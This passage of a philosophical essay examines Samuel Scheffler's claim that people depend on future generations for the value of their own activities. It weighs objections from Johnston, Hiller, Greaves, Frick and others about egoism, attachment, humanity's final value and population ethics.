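The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for the Boston Review, argues that making the value of our lives depend on a human future could lead to a regress. Presumably not every future would do, since he would find it just as demoralising as extinction if our descendants were going to be docile food for aliens. On this view, then, people can lead valuable lives only if some later people do too. But humanity will end, and the last generation will have no successors, so their lives can't be valuable. Then their parents' lives can't be valuable either, and so on back to the first human beings. Value would work like a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money and fails when no new investors arrive.

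Johnston isn't sure that Scheffler accepts the stronger requirement, but he doubts that anyone can comfortably hold the weaker one without it. He avoids the problem by saying that much of what is good in life needs no successors. He mentions the joys of eating, music and talking with friends, which nobody has to validate later.

The backward argument only works if a generation without successors has *no* valuable lives, but Scheffler's conjecture says only that many things would matter less. Suppose the things that don't depend on successors give each generation 40 units of value, and each generation also gains half as much value as the next one has. Then every generation still has valuable lives. The last generation has 40 units, the one before it has 60, the one before that has 70, and earlier generations get closer and closer to 80.

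The same numbers raise a different problem, because a generation with five others still to come already has almost 79 of the possible 80 units, and the hundredth generation after it makes practically no difference. The numbers are only an illustration, but Johnston makes a similar point about self-regarding reasons. Each person may need humanity to last a few generations beyond her own death, but that need would give her no reason to object to a later catastrophe. This kind of dependence could explain why an infertile world is frightening, but not why anyone should care about people ten thousand years from now.

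### Do unborn strangers matter more than our own survival?

Scheffler draws a striking conclusion about the limits of egoism. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long. People know this, but they don't regard it as a catastrophe or conclude that their activities are worthless.
2. In the infertile world, people die no earlier than they would have anyway. The difference is that nobody else will be born.
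3. People would regard this as a catastrophe, and would lose confidence in much of what they do.
4. So, in these respects, the existence of unborn strangers matters more to us than our own survival and the survival of the people we love.

One objection is that we grow up knowing that we will die, whereas infertility would come as a shock. Scheffler grants that the shock would have an effect of its own, but he doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be cheerful about it. He thinks they might never have had our confidence.

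Another objection, a practical one, is that the youngest, with nobody to support them in old age, might be less willing to support their parents, who might then do less for *their* parents. Scheffler's caregiver robots would solve this problem. But according to Johnston, Wolf and another commentator, Harry Frankfurt, object in the 2013 volume that losing the ability to value things is itself bad for the person who loses it. If infertility would leave the engineer unable to care about anything, she has a self-regarding reason to hope that it never happens, however good the robots are.

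According to Johnston, Scheffler replied that little depends on the word "egoism". Near the end of the lectures, Scheffler had already conceded that his argument mainly shows how much we depend on later people, and that it would be misleading to see it as evidence of hidden altruism. He later treated this dependence as a source of what he calls reasons of interest.

The drug example suggests that our concern involves more than dependence. If the engineer only wanted her enthusiasm back, the drug would suit her as well as a cure for infertility. If she would much rather have the cure, she cares whether later people exist. An egoist can answer that living under a delusion is bad for her. But then he has to explain why this delusion would be so bad, and the natural explanation is that she wanted to protect real people.

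Hiller describes a different pill, which would remove a concern for others that the person taking it doesn't really endorse. He suspects that many of us do something similar when we immerse ourselves in our phones and jobs to avoid hearing about other people's suffering. Someone who would gladly take this pill may not value other people very deeply, even if their troubles upset him now. We could be confident about the engineer's concern only if she would refuse both the drug and the pill.

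According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt also suggests that the desire for humanity to continue may be little more than a product of natural selection. Scheffler had answered a similar point about the wish for descendants. Parental love presumably has an evolutionary explanation too, but that doesn't make it less real.

Hiller has a more damaging objection to the comparison in the argument. The people in James's novel won't live on indefinitely, and nobody will come after them, so their despair may be a response to both losses together. He compares them to someone who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She can lose the apples without much harm, but if she then loses the oranges, she will die. It would be silly to conclude that oranges are worth more than apples, because she could have lost the oranges first.

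Hiller gives numbers to the combinations that Scheffler discusses. The question mark is for one that he doesn't:

| | Later generations exist | No later generations |
|---|---|---|
| We live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| We live normal lives | 10,000 | 100 |

Whether later generations matter more to us than our own survival depends on how much we would value living indefinitely without them. Suppose living indefinitely with later generations is worth 11,000 to us, living normal lives with them, as we do now, is worth 10,000, and living normal lives without them is worth 100. We lose only 1,000 by not living indefinitely and would lose 9,900 more if later generations disappeared, which makes later generations seem far more important to us. But if living indefinitely without them is worth 10,500, people who were going to live indefinitely would lose only 500 if there were no later generations,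 and they would prefer their own long lives to our present situation. Scheffler is right if the value is instead 1,000. The infertile world doesn't show which value is correct. Hiller suspects that many or most people would choose to live on themselves, though he admits that this is a guess and that some would refuse because they expect endless life to be tedious.

He also doubts that people are as calm about death as Scheffler supposes. Nearly every death leaves somebody grieving. Many people believe in a personal afterlife, perhaps because they couldn't bear not to, and Scheffler leaves them out when he talks about what "we" feel.

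Scheffler describes a more direct choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, and living longer as the only person on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation. But he would also rather die along with everybody else than live on alone, so his choice may mostly show that he sees no prospect of a worthwhile life by himself. Niko Kolodny, who edited the 2013 book, suggested a variant in which you live to a ripe old age and humanity perishes when you do. This removes the problem of solitude, but choosing the longer life now means that billions of other people die, which anyone with a little benevolence would want to prevent.

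Johnston thinks a fair test must remove this difference in numbers. He imagines belonging to a tribe that makes up half of humanity and has become infertile. Either everyone in the tribe dies now and the other half of humanity continues for several more generations, or the tribe's members live out their natural lives and humanity ends a few generations after that. He doesn't know which he would choose, and he adds that people are likely to flatter themselves when they predict their own choices.

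He also objects to inferring that something matters more than other things because they couldn't matter without it. Nothing would matter to anyone if the Big Bang hadn't happened, but nobody thinks that the Big Bang matters more than her children. Scheffler had anticipated this objection with the example of oxygen. Without oxygen nobody would be alive to value anything, but the continuation of human life also matters to us in its own right. We would see the end of human life as a *reason* to think that other things mattered less. This is a good answer to the claim that later people are merely a background condition. But it doesn't tell us how much they matter in their own right, which we would need to know to compare them with the people we love. So the argument supports the engineer's concern for later people as well as her concern for herself and her family, but it doesn't establish which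 is greater.

### Would an impartial person react differently?

Scheffler also treats the expected dismay as evidence about valuing. He thinks it suggests that we care about more than experiences and good consequences, and that we want to preserve what we value. He thinks it also suggests that we want a "personalised" relation to the future, in which the world after our death is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers.

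Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, replies that a person with none of these attitudes would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues. Someone who thinks that only experiences have value, and that we should bring about as much value as possible, could be distressed by what the last generation will go through, as he would be by any other great suffering. He could also regret the good experiences that nobody will have. It wouldn't matter to him whether later people shared his values or remembered his name.

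Cholbi thinks people would abandon even Scheffler's refusal to do sums once they had a choice to make. If we could prevent extinction only by creating generations whose lives were barely worth living because of environmental damage, no reasonable person would ignore how badly those generations would live. He also questions whether valuing something means wanting to preserve it. Childhood may be valuable, for example, but it would be misguided to want to remain a child forever.

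If he is right, we can't tell from someone's dismay at extinction whether their concern is impartial or comes from attachment, because both would produce it. Timmerman describes a case in which the two would produce different amounts of dismay, although he uses it for another purpose. In it, astronomers have overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and flourish for hundreds of millions of years. These beings won't share our history or our way of life, but their lives will be as good as ours. Then we discover that a black hole will destroy the planet just before they appear. Timmerman thinks we should regret this, and that the *impartial* part of our regret about human extinction should be similar in size.

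Our reaction to the planet's fate suggests how much of our distress about an infertile Earth would be impartial. If people would be equally distressed about both, their concern for humanity could be wholly impartial. It seems more likely that most of us would be briefly sorry about the planet and then carry on with our lives. If so, impartial regret accounts for little of the despair that Scheffler predicts, and the rest has to come from attachment or self-interest. An impartial theorist can say that we ought to be more upset about the planet, and on her view she is right. But if she thinks our reactions need correcting, she can't also use them as evidence that our concern is impartial.

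### Evidence about actual reactions

All of this relies on guesses about how people would feel, but psychologists have collected some relevant evidence. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors. They studied 2,507 people in three samples, from the British public, the American public and British students. Schubert (2018) said in a talk that they recruited participants online and slightly altered Parfit's comparison.

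The participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not think extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. Schubert and colleagues conclude that an important reason is that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering rather than the long-term consequences. When extinction meant losing a utopian future, participants did judge it uniquely bad.

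These results are some evidence against the idea that most people care greatly about the end of humanity as such. If they did, we would expect them to find a catastrophe with no survivors especially bad. But so many deaths may distract people from everything else that would be lost, which is why Scheffler moved from the asteroid case to the infertility case. Another limitation is that the researchers measured how bad people think extinction is, whereas the afterlife conjecture is about what would happen to people's interest in their own activities. Someone could rate extinction as only slightly worse than near-extinction and still find, in an infertile world, that she could no longer see the point of her job. To test the conjecture directly, researchers would have to ask people how they would feel about such activities, and people might predict their own reactions wrongly.

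People's behavior gives Scheffler less support. Hiller cites a large economics literature finding that people give much less weight to goods for future generations than to goods for themselves, and he doubts that we would be so reckless with the climate if we expected to suffer most of the harm. But some researchers think people discount later generations' goods in much the same way as their own future goods. Shopping and driving habits may also be a bad guide to what people value most. Scheffler's explanation is that we take the collective afterlife for granted and so never notice how much we rely on it.

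Psychologists have also studied generativity, Erik Erikson's 1950 term for a concern for future generations that tends to deepen in later life, partly because people wish to leave a legacy. Hiller says more recent work supports the idea. Generativity fits the engineer well, since she wants somebody to improve on her bracing. But a wish to leave something to one's successors could be common even if most people could cope without successors.

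Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, describes how lightly many Americans took the prospect of nuclear war in the early 1960s. A report for the Eisenhower administration suggested that it might give people a chance to be heroic, and *Life* and *Time* ran stories in which families came out of their shelters after a few days and started to rebuild. Alarmed by this optimism, the political thinker Hans Morgenthau wrote an essay against it in 1961. He argued that people come to terms with death by leaving something behind for others, and that a nuclear war would destroy those works along with everyone who might remember them. The magazines had imagined a war with survivors, so we can learn little from their readers' calm about how they would have felt if they had expected no one to survive.

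## Scheffler's four reasons and the charge of self-interest

In his 2018 book, Scheffler expects that people in an infertile world would despair at the loss of later generations. He infers that people already have reasons to want those generations to exist and to live well, even if they have never put these reasons into words. He identifies reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity.

We have reasons of interest because much of what we do, like the engineer's work on bracing, is worth less if nobody comes after us. Westerink explains that Scheffler has in mind long-term projects and traditions, but also activities such as politics, religious worship and even organised sport, which let people take part in something larger than themselves. Scheffler also includes history and literature, which help people imagine what the future might bring. He says a philosopher wants to be more than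 "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary". Without such activities, people would find it much harder to live what he calls value-laden lives, so it is in their interest that there are later people who make the activities worthwhile.

Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. A retired bus driver might have no children, no unfinished work and no wish to be remembered, yet be heartbroken to learn that the last human beings will die in two hundred years. His activities still have as much point as before, so his grief looks more like what people feel when someone they love is in danger. Scheffler thinks many of us love humanity in this way but seldom notice, because we take its survival for granted. Philosophers disagree about what the bus driver loves. Wallace, for instance, thinks it is a species together with its history of cultural and personal meanings.

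Reasons of valuation concern the other things we value. Meijers and Wolters quote Scheffler as saying that "the future of humanity is the future of value". His examples of things we value include beautiful singing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes. An alto in a village choir may not care much for humanity as a whole, but she wants there to be choirs, and choirs need people. Extinction would end singing, and nobody would be left to value anything.

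Reasons of reciprocity are the most surprising, because later people seem unable to do anything for us. For example, they can't punish us for leaving them a ruined climate. Philosophers who base justice on mutual advantage call this the non-reciprocity problem. Scheffler replies that while later people depend on us causally, for their existence and living conditions, we also depend on them for our peace of mind and for the value of much of what we do. He thinks this "genuine mutual dependence" (quoted in Corvino 2022, *Why we need future generations*) gives us reason to take their interests seriously.

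Two neighbours who mind each other's children have reasons of reciprocity to keep doing so, but our relation to future people is only loosely similar. Your neighbour has already done something for you and may stop if you don't return the favour, whereas people in 2190 have done nothing yet. Our peace of mind also depends on our *expecting* them to exist, so it would survive if we were wrong. Only the value of our activities could depend on whether they really exist. Meijers and Wolters find it a little elusive how any of this produces a reason that isn't moral. Scheffler's answer is that people who are moved by reciprocity in ordinary life will find this relation similar enough to move them too.

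Scheffler's four reasons may not be four distinct kinds. Greaves sees reciprocity as an extension of interest, and love as a special case of valuation. Meijers and Wolters suspect that love is the basis of the rest, since we wouldn't put so much into projects that outlast us if we didn't already care what happened later. They note that Scheffler acknowledges some uncertainty about how his reasons fit together.

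### The conservative disposition

On Scheffler's view, a conservative disposition unites the reasons, a tendency to want the things we value to last and to do well. In his Oxford lectures he compared it with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that it is reasonable to be biased in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose you have a chair worth 5 units of value. You can keep it and acquire something else worth 5, or destroy it to get something worth 10. You end up with 10 units either way, so a utilitarian who cares only about the total will be indifferent. Cohen thought that every sane person would see something to regret in destroying the chair.

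Scheffler shifts attention from the valued thing to the person who values it. If an antique rug has been in your family for generations, you may have reasons to look after it that other people don't have and that don't apply to equally fine rugs. He thinks this kind of attachment requires acquaintance, which is impossible with things that have never existed. Nobody can value friends she hasn't yet made as she values her present friends. In an example that Westerink repeats, a painter can't value next year's project the way she values her current one, though next year's may turn out better.

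Our attachments can give us reason to care about people who don't exist yet, because the things we are attached to exist now and need later people if they are to continue. The alto's choir, for example, will eventually need altos who haven't been born. So, as Wallace argues, reasons of love are not directly about future individuals. The bus driver's love of humanity gives him reason to want it to flourish in 2190, but it gives him reason to care about the floods in Ana's city only as part of how humanity is doing. An impartial person cares about the floods because of what they are like for Ana.

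The disposition is compatible with wanting some things to end. You can enjoy a dinner with friends and be glad when they go home, but you would be sorry if people stopped having such dinners. It is also compatible with change, because people often have to be inventive to preserve what they value. Scheffler also thinks extinction would be bad partly because no *new* things of value would appear, which is harder to explain, since nobody can be attached to those things yet. Presumably people are attached to practices such as composing, which would hardly be the same if they stopped producing anything new.

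Some philosophers think it is irrational to favour what already exists. Scheffler answers that he can't see what the neutral alternative would be, since we couldn't attach ourselves equally to actual things and to things that may never exist. We could try to give up attachment completely, but a reason to do that would be an objection to attachment itself, not to its timing. In *One Life to Lead*, Scheffler later made attachment central to his account of what it means to lead a human life. *All in good time* (2026), a commentary on that book, suggests that we have more fundamental reasons than our relationships to reject the temporal neutrality that Parfit endorsed.

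Scheffler may well be right about attachment, but this doesn't refute Sidgwick's claim about happiness. The fact that nobody can yet love a child who will be born in fifty years doesn't mean that her toothache will matter less than one today.

### Reasons without attachment

Scheffler accepts that there are attachment-independent reasons, which people have because a thing is valuable, whether or not they value it themselves. For example, a guest who has no interest in rugs still has some reason not to walk across yours in muddy boots. Scheffler thinks these reasons are weaker than the ones that come from attachment. Westerink explains the difference partly by what the reasons call for. Some reasons only count against harming or destroying a thing, while attachment also gives us reasons to go out of our way to benefit it. The guest should wipe his boots, but you should be the one to pay for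 repairs. Scheffler also allows beneficence, "properly understood", some role in our thinking about future generations.

However, he denies that a thing's value is enough to give us a reason to create more of it. If string quartets are valuable, we don't automatically have reason to create as many as possible, and the same goes for happy people. This is one of his main disagreements with the total view, and part of why he thinks we can do without an axiology. The bus driver can have reason to hope that humanity survives without knowing how to rank populations of different sizes.

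Meijers and Wolters think Scheffler relies on an axiology anyway. Scheffler says people may have attachment-independent reasons to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, under conditions in which human beings flourish. Meijers and Wolters take this to imply that a world where humanity goes on flourishing is better than one where it doesn't. This ranks worlds, although the ranking is very short and perhaps doesn't depend on how many people there are.

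The objection is weaker against reasons of love. A father can want his daughter to win a race without thinking that the world will be better if she does, and the bus driver can want humanity to continue in the same way. But attachment-independent reasons don't depend on anyone's desires or attachments. If even an outsider has reason to help humanity continue, the natural explanation is that something good would otherwise be lost. Scheffler might say that an outsider should respect humanity as a visitor respects a shrine, without believing that the world needs shrines. This would explain why the outsider shouldn't destroy humanity, but it would explain less well why he should help humanity continue *indefinitely*.

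In a footnote to *The Afterlife*, Scheffler considered a much stronger axiology, on which human existence has so much impersonal value that any outcome with people is better than any outcome without them. He found it implausible that this explains our reactions to extinction, though he didn't argue against it. Meijers and Wolters attribute a far more modest axiology to him, which he could accept without solving Parfit's puzzles. But such a short ranking gives little guidance when people flourish in two futures that differ only in how many people there are.

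### Greaves's dilemma

Critics have focused on reasons of interest because they look like plain self-interest. Corvino thinks we can restate Scheffler's theory in terms of self-interest, although Scheffler didn't intend it. In that version, a life full of worthwhile activities is better for the person living it. Many of those activities depend on successors, so each of us needs successors for our own sake.

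Greaves presents Scheffler with a dilemma. If reasons of interest are prudential, they are at least independent of Scheffler's other reasons, because someone could want their own life to be valuable without caring about later people. But she thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give such reasons any significant attention when the happiness and existence of quadrillions of people are at stake. She contrasts these stakes with someone hanging out the laundry who reflects that they feel better about their own life because their activities will benefit future generations.

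If Scheffler's reasons of interest aren't prudential, Greaves doesn't see what they add. He replies that we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they matter to us, and that they don't matter to us "solely because we have an interest in their survival". Greaves finds this obscure. If the basic fact is that later people matter *to us*, reasons of interest seem to reduce to love and valuation. If the basic fact is simply that they matter, the reasons reduce to the impartial ones that utilitarians already accept.

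The word "grotesque" fits someone who cares most about his own contentment over the laundry, but it doesn't fit everyone who has a prudential reason. A lifeboat volunteer may find that the work has given her life a direction it lacked. Nobody should think worse of her for that, as long as she would still go out on a night when she was sick of it. Greaves's comparison shows that the prudential reason is tiny beside the lives at stake, if we add them up as she does, but it can still be a reason.

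Greaves also doubts, in an aside, whether our lives are better because later people will exist. If you have a daughter, your life may go better if you look after her well, but that doesn't mean it goes better than if you had never had her. Similarly, it may be good for us to work for later people given that there will be some, even if we would be no worse off without them. She adds that wanting others to need us is common but not obviously healthy. Scheffler needs the afterlife conjecture to support the stronger claim that later people's existence makes our lives better, so any doubts about the conjecture are also doubts about reasons of interest.

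### A stake in someone else's life

A smaller case makes Scheffler's reply easier to judge. Suppose the engineer's oldest friend, Judith, needs a dangerous operation. The engineer has a stake in the outcome because she will be bereaved if Judith dies, but she has that stake only because she loves Judith. It would be absurd to think she loves Judith in order to avoid bereavement, since she could have avoided it more reliably by not making friends. Scheffler says much the same about later people.

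It is harder to say whether the engineer's stake gives her a further reason to want the operation to succeed, or whether this counts her love twice. Suppose Judith's brother is fond of both women and is deciding whether to pay for a better surgeon. He has one reason for Judith's sake, because she might die, and another for the engineer's sake, because she might lose her friend. These reasons are different because they concern the good of different people. If he heard that the engineer had died the day before, he would no longer have her grief to prevent, but his reason to save Judith for her own sake would be as strong as before.

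The engineer can have both reasons too, though it would be odd for a friend to think much about her own loss beforehand. So the fact that her stake depends on her love doesn't show that it is nothing more than her love. The same is true of her stake in future drivers. Their survival is good for them, and it may also be good for her if her life's work saves them.

Greaves is right, though, that on this reading reasons of interest give us no independent ground for caring. Suppose a man asks why he should worry about later people, and we answer that his life will be worse without them. If this is true only of people who already care, it gives him no reason to start. Those who already care learn only that they have more to lose, though that could still affect their decisions. As Corvino remarks, philosophers tend to treat looking after future generations as a net sacrifice by the living. If the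 engineer's work on the test rig makes her own life better, she gives up less than it seems.

But some of our interest in later people doesn't depend on caring about them. Corvino thinks this is the more important part. Companies invest in products for customers who aren't yet born, and he cites an estimate that spending on research and development reached $2.9 trillion in 2019. Governments issue long-term bonds that later taxpayers will help to repay. Both kinds of spending create jobs now, and people would lose many of those jobs if nobody expected later generations to exist.

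To compare this economic dependence with the kind Scheffler describes, Corvino imagines that aliens secretly infect humanity with a virus that makes everyone infertile. They tell only one person, a cancer researcher, and threaten to kill her if she reveals it within a year. She knows that nobody will carry on her work, but she still has her salary, her reputation and the pleasure of solving hard problems. Corvino thinks these could be enough to keep her going. He expects her to give up after the news gets out, when investors withdraw their money and her colleagues' admiration fades. He concludes that we need future generations mainly for economic reasons.

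His story shows that people have several motives for going to work, which Scheffler can accept. It doesn't show that the researcher has lost little, because she might go to the laboratory every morning and be miserable there. Purely economic considerations also give us little reason to want later people to *exist*, since markets respond only to what people expect. If an asteroid will wipe out humanity in a hundred and fifty years and nobody discovers this in our lifetime, our investments and pensions will be as safe as they would otherwise be, though the engineer's bracing may still be pointless.

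### What the drug leaves open

If the engineer would rather have the all-powerful being's cure for infertility than its drug, she doesn't care only about her own experiences. But she could still be an egoist. On some theories of welfare, a person's life goes better only if her projects really succeed. An egoist who accepts such a theory would also prefer the cure, so the engineer's preference doesn't show that she cares about the drivers for their own sake.

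We often treat people's projects as if they could succeed or fail after their deaths. *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* gives the example of Amy, who leaves money for veterinary research. We should honour her bequest because it is what she wanted. Caesar expected people to admire him for centuries, and would have thought it much worse to be forgotten. If people can benefit from having their desires fulfilled after they die, the engineer has a prudential stake in what happens to her bridges after her death.

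The substitute project test can separate these possibilities. Suppose the being also offers to leave humanity infertile, tell the engineer so, and give her different work that will succeed in her lifetime. All three offers would be equally pleasant for her, and her life would go exactly as well with the substitute as with the cure.

| What the engineer cares about | Drug or cure? | Substitute or cure? |
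|---|---|---|
| Only her own experiences | No preference | No preference |
| Only her own good, including real success | Cure | No preference |
| Later people as well as her own good | Cure | Cure |

So her choice between the substitute and the cure is the more informative one, except on the broadest theories of welfare, under which no substitute is possible.

The egoist who values real success has another problem. Success at a project is normally good for you because you achieved an aim you had. The engineer's aim is to keep people from dying on bridges. If she cared only about her own good, she would hardly have this aim, and so achieving it wouldn't be *her* success. People sometimes adopt a goal just to have one, as when they start a jigsaw, but fifteen years of work to protect strangers isn't much like that. An egoist can still insist that her own good is her only *reason* to work, but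 he needs another argument for this.

### Justifying concern or describing it

Greaves's worry that Scheffler only describes our concern applies especially to love and valuation. It would be decisive if an attachment were only a tendency to become distressed, but on Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and this belief can be false. For example, a man who has inherited a feud with the family next door might be proud of it, think his pride appropriate, and want his son to carry it on. He would have every attitude on Scheffler's list but no good reason to hand the feud down, because it isn't worth continuing.

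Love of humanity therefore justifies concern only if humanity is worth loving. Meijers and Wolters aren't sure anyone can show this without relying on moral claims. The obvious argument is that humanity consists of people, whose lives matter. This seems to support Greaves's suggestion that our love of humanity stems from the same facts about value that utilitarians start from.

That goes too far, as Judith's case shows. Judith is worth loving partly because she is a person, but every other patient on the ward is a person too. The engineer sits by *her* bed because they have been friends for forty years. A value that anybody can recognise may therefore be a condition of the engineer's reason without being the whole of it. Classifying the reason as moral, which Greaves thinks is the most charitable reading of Scheffler, doesn't show that it is impartial, since parents presumably have moral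 reasons to look after their own children and those reasons are partial.

The comparison with friendship is less helpful when the object of love is humanity, because there are no other humanities to compare ours with. We can't easily tell how much of the bus driver's concern comes from humanity's value and how much from its being his own species. Scheffler also can't offer attachment-based reasons to someone who has no such attachment. In *The Afterlife*, he explains that by what "we" value he means what is valued by himself and whoever else shares his attitudes, however many people that is. A hermit who cares only about his peace and quiet has only the weaker, attachment-independent reasons to help humanity survive, whereas on the impartial view he has the same reason as everybody else.

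### How strong the reasons are

Meijers and Wolters doubt that Scheffler's non-moral reasons matter much even to people who have them. They imagine an elaborate explanation of why people in rich countries have non-moral reasons to end global poverty. The explanation would probably be correct, but those reasons would be trivial compared with how bad and wrong poverty is. They think Scheffler's reasons are relatively trivial too, and that other considerations can easily outweigh them because we have no obligation to act on them.

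A reason can be strong without being moral. Love, for example, can be a strong reason to move to another continent. But the parallel is convincing when later people will exist and live badly. If Ana's city floods every spring, the main reason to have prevented the floods is the harm they do to the people there, and it would be strange to put the future of choral singing first.

The parallel is less convincing for extinction. Poor people are suffering now, but if humanity dies out because people can't have children, there will be no later people to suffer. On the simple person-affecting view, apart from the hardships of the last generation, there may then be no moral reason large enough to make the bus driver's love of humanity seem trivial. On the total view there is an enormous one. So whether Scheffler's reasons are comparatively weak depends partly on a dispute he hoped to avoid. Meijers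 and Wolters see an advantage in his reasons, which give us a second defence against indifference if nobody settles that dispute.

They also think the main value of his account may be motivational. Westerink's thesis applies it to the "affluence dilemma", in which rich societies would have to make many of the changes needed to limit climate change but will suffer least if they don't. Some environmental campaigners respond by telling people what they themselves will lose, such as local landscapes or the chance to go skiing, because losses affect people more than gains do. Westerink proposes adding the loss of a human future, which would also deprive people's own activities of value. The suggestion is reasonable, but this loss is harder to notice than a lack of snow, because on Scheffler's own account people are hardly aware of how much they rely on later generations.

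Meijers and Wolters suggest one way Scheffler's reasons might support obligations after all. Perhaps justice requires us to protect each other's ability to live by our own ideas of a good life. If most of those ideas depend on later generations existing, we may owe it to our contemporaries, rather than to future people, to look after the future. This duty would rest on the same stake that Greaves found grotesque, but the stake would be other people's, as it was when Judith's brother had reason to spare the engineer grief.

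Such duties would have limits, because justice doesn't normally guarantee that people's projects succeed. A woman whose idea of a good life includes worshipping in a new cathedral can't demand that her neighbours build one. She has a better case if she asks them not to demolish the cathedral she already worships in. Asking others not to put humanity's survival at risk is more like this second demand. But the claim would extend only as far into the future as the idea of a good life held by the person making it requires, which for many people may be no more than a few generations.

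## Humanity as a thing of value and debts to the past

The retired bus driver's love of humanity gives him a reason to protect it only if humanity is worth loving. If it is worth loving because human lives are good, his reason again depends on adding up welfare. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts this with the view that humanity itself has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it brings about. The fitting response to something with final value is to try to preserve it. Many people think of coral reefs and great paintings in this way.

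### Final value

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity doesn't go extinct. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, other people will survive them. If humanity is valuable in the way a reef is, we can explain why that matters without counting the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

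A reason of this kind is impartial. Someone who has never been diving has some reason to help save a reef, and an intelligent alien with no ties to us could see humanity as remarkable and have reason to save it too. But the alien's reason need not depend on adding up the value of individual lives. Final value belongs to the species as a whole, and ten billion people don't obviously have ten times as much of it as one billion. This is consistent with Frick's view, shared by some other philosophers, that the happiness of possible people is not a reason to create them.

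He has to defend that denial against an objection from the philosopher John Broome. Broome calls it the intuition of neutrality when people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, and he complains that this kind of neutrality is greedy. Take three outcomes:

- A: Tom has a welfare of 10, and there is nobody else.
- B: Tom has 9, and Una also exists, with 6.
- C: Tom has 10, and Una also exists, with 4.

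Suppose that adding Una is neutral, whether she has 4 or 6. C only adds Una to A, so C is not worse than A. B is better than C, because the same two people exist in both and have 15 between them instead of 14. So B can't be worse than A either, even though Tom is worse off in B and the only other change, adding Una, is neutral.

Anyone who thinks that new lives add nothing of value needs an answer to this. But the claim that humanity has final value doesn't depend on the answer. A total utilitarian willing to accept a value other than welfare could count humanity's final value as one more reason to prevent extinction, although it might make little practical difference next to Greaves's 10^16 lives.

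It is harder to say what the valuable thing is. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, quote a thought experiment of Frick's in which each generation dies, leaving nothing behind, before the next is born. The species survives, but Frick thinks it has lost much of what is valuable about humanity, such as our sense of history, our traditions and the relationships between parents and children. Lasting longer is also not always an improvement. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that one person who lived for two billion years might add less to humanity's value than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years.

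*‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means, warns that many writers seem to build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. If "humanity" means our history, traditions and love for our children, it is obviously valuable. But the species that has those things also has wars and torture chambers, so we still need an argument that the species as a whole is worth sustaining.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that humanity will end sooner or later and that, from an abstract, impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when. It is good that there have been tigers, but he doubts that another million years of tigers would make the universe any better. He thinks concern for the survival of our species makes sense only from a local, personal point of view. People want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children. This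 wish can be a central part of a good life, though it becomes pathological if taken too far. If he is right, the reasons to avoid extinction are agent-relative, so each generation has its own reasons, which concern its own successors.

A defender of final value can answer that we do think it a loss when a reef dies early, without first checking whether the world has already had enough reef. That seems right, but it is hard to be sure our regret is impersonal, because we would have liked to see the reef ourselves.

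Humanity's final value also gives only limited support to concern for how later people will live. A fourteenth-century village had everything that disappears in Frick's thought experiment, including a history, traditions, and parents who loved their children, yet a great many of those children died. The value of humanity might give an outsider reason to want such villages to continue, but the reason to send a doctor is that children are dying.

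### Loving a species and caring about its members

Wallace starts from the bus driver's membership in humanity, which he understands as a species together with the meanings it has sustained. Because the driver belongs to humanity, the driver's reason to value it is agent-relative, even if outsiders also have some reason to value it. That reason isn't directly about anyone who will live in 2190. Similarly, a supporter of a football club wants it to have a good goalkeeper in forty years, but he can't yet be fond of that goalkeeper, and any other equally good one would do just as well.

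This indirectness helps with the choice between cheap coal and a strict climate law. That choice was puzzling because it changed who would be born, so Ana couldn't complain that coal had made her worse off. But humanity exists under either policy. If it does worse under one, someone who loves humanity has a reason to choose the other, even if he can't point to an individual victim.

But a species can do well in one sense while its members do badly. There are more chickens than ever before, and most of them live in misery. This is less of a problem for Wallace's richer idea of humanity, since people who lived like battery hens could hardly sustain a literature. Still, he notes that the social conditions that meet most people's basic needs might turn out to be bad for great cultural achievements, as Nietzsche sometimes feared. Love of humanity would then favor both meeting those needs and promoting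 those achievements, even though the two conflict. A decent person would want the needs met first, out of concern for the people themselves.

Wallace also sees why someone attached to humanity might be wary of changing human nature. Art, science and sport depend to some extent on our biological limits. Nobody would admire a marathon runner if people never got tired. Genetic enhancement might therefore take away the value some activities have for us, even if the enhanced people were happier than we are.

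The love that Wallace describes may also matter to the person who feels it. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, reads Scheffler as claiming that our lives have meaning largely because we contribute to the well-being of later people. Many commentators replied that doing some good for ourselves or for people we already love would be enough to give our lives meaning. Metz thinks the meaning comes from our *attachment* to humanity's flourishing, whether or not we contribute to it. An old man in a nursing home who can no longer do anything for his grandchildren would have much emptier days if he didn't care how they were getting on.

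If Metz is right, Timmerman's advice to people in an infertile world helps less than it seemed to. A cancer researcher who takes up famine relief has found another way to contribute, but she hasn't replaced what she was attached to. The bus driver, who was never going to contribute anything to life in 2190, has lost just as much as she has. On this account his reason is agent-relative, and it is partly prudential if a meaningful life is better for him. It also covers the welfare of later people, because he is attached to humanity's flourishing, not just its survival.

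In *On maximizing happiness*, Jonathan Bennett (1978) is passionately in favour of a long future for humanity and its descendants, but he doesn't try to justify this attachment, which he calls a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference". He holds that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person would then be miserable, not because misery threatens a merely possible person. He likewise rejects the idea that possible people's happiness gives us a reason to create them, so he can't object to extinction on their behalf.

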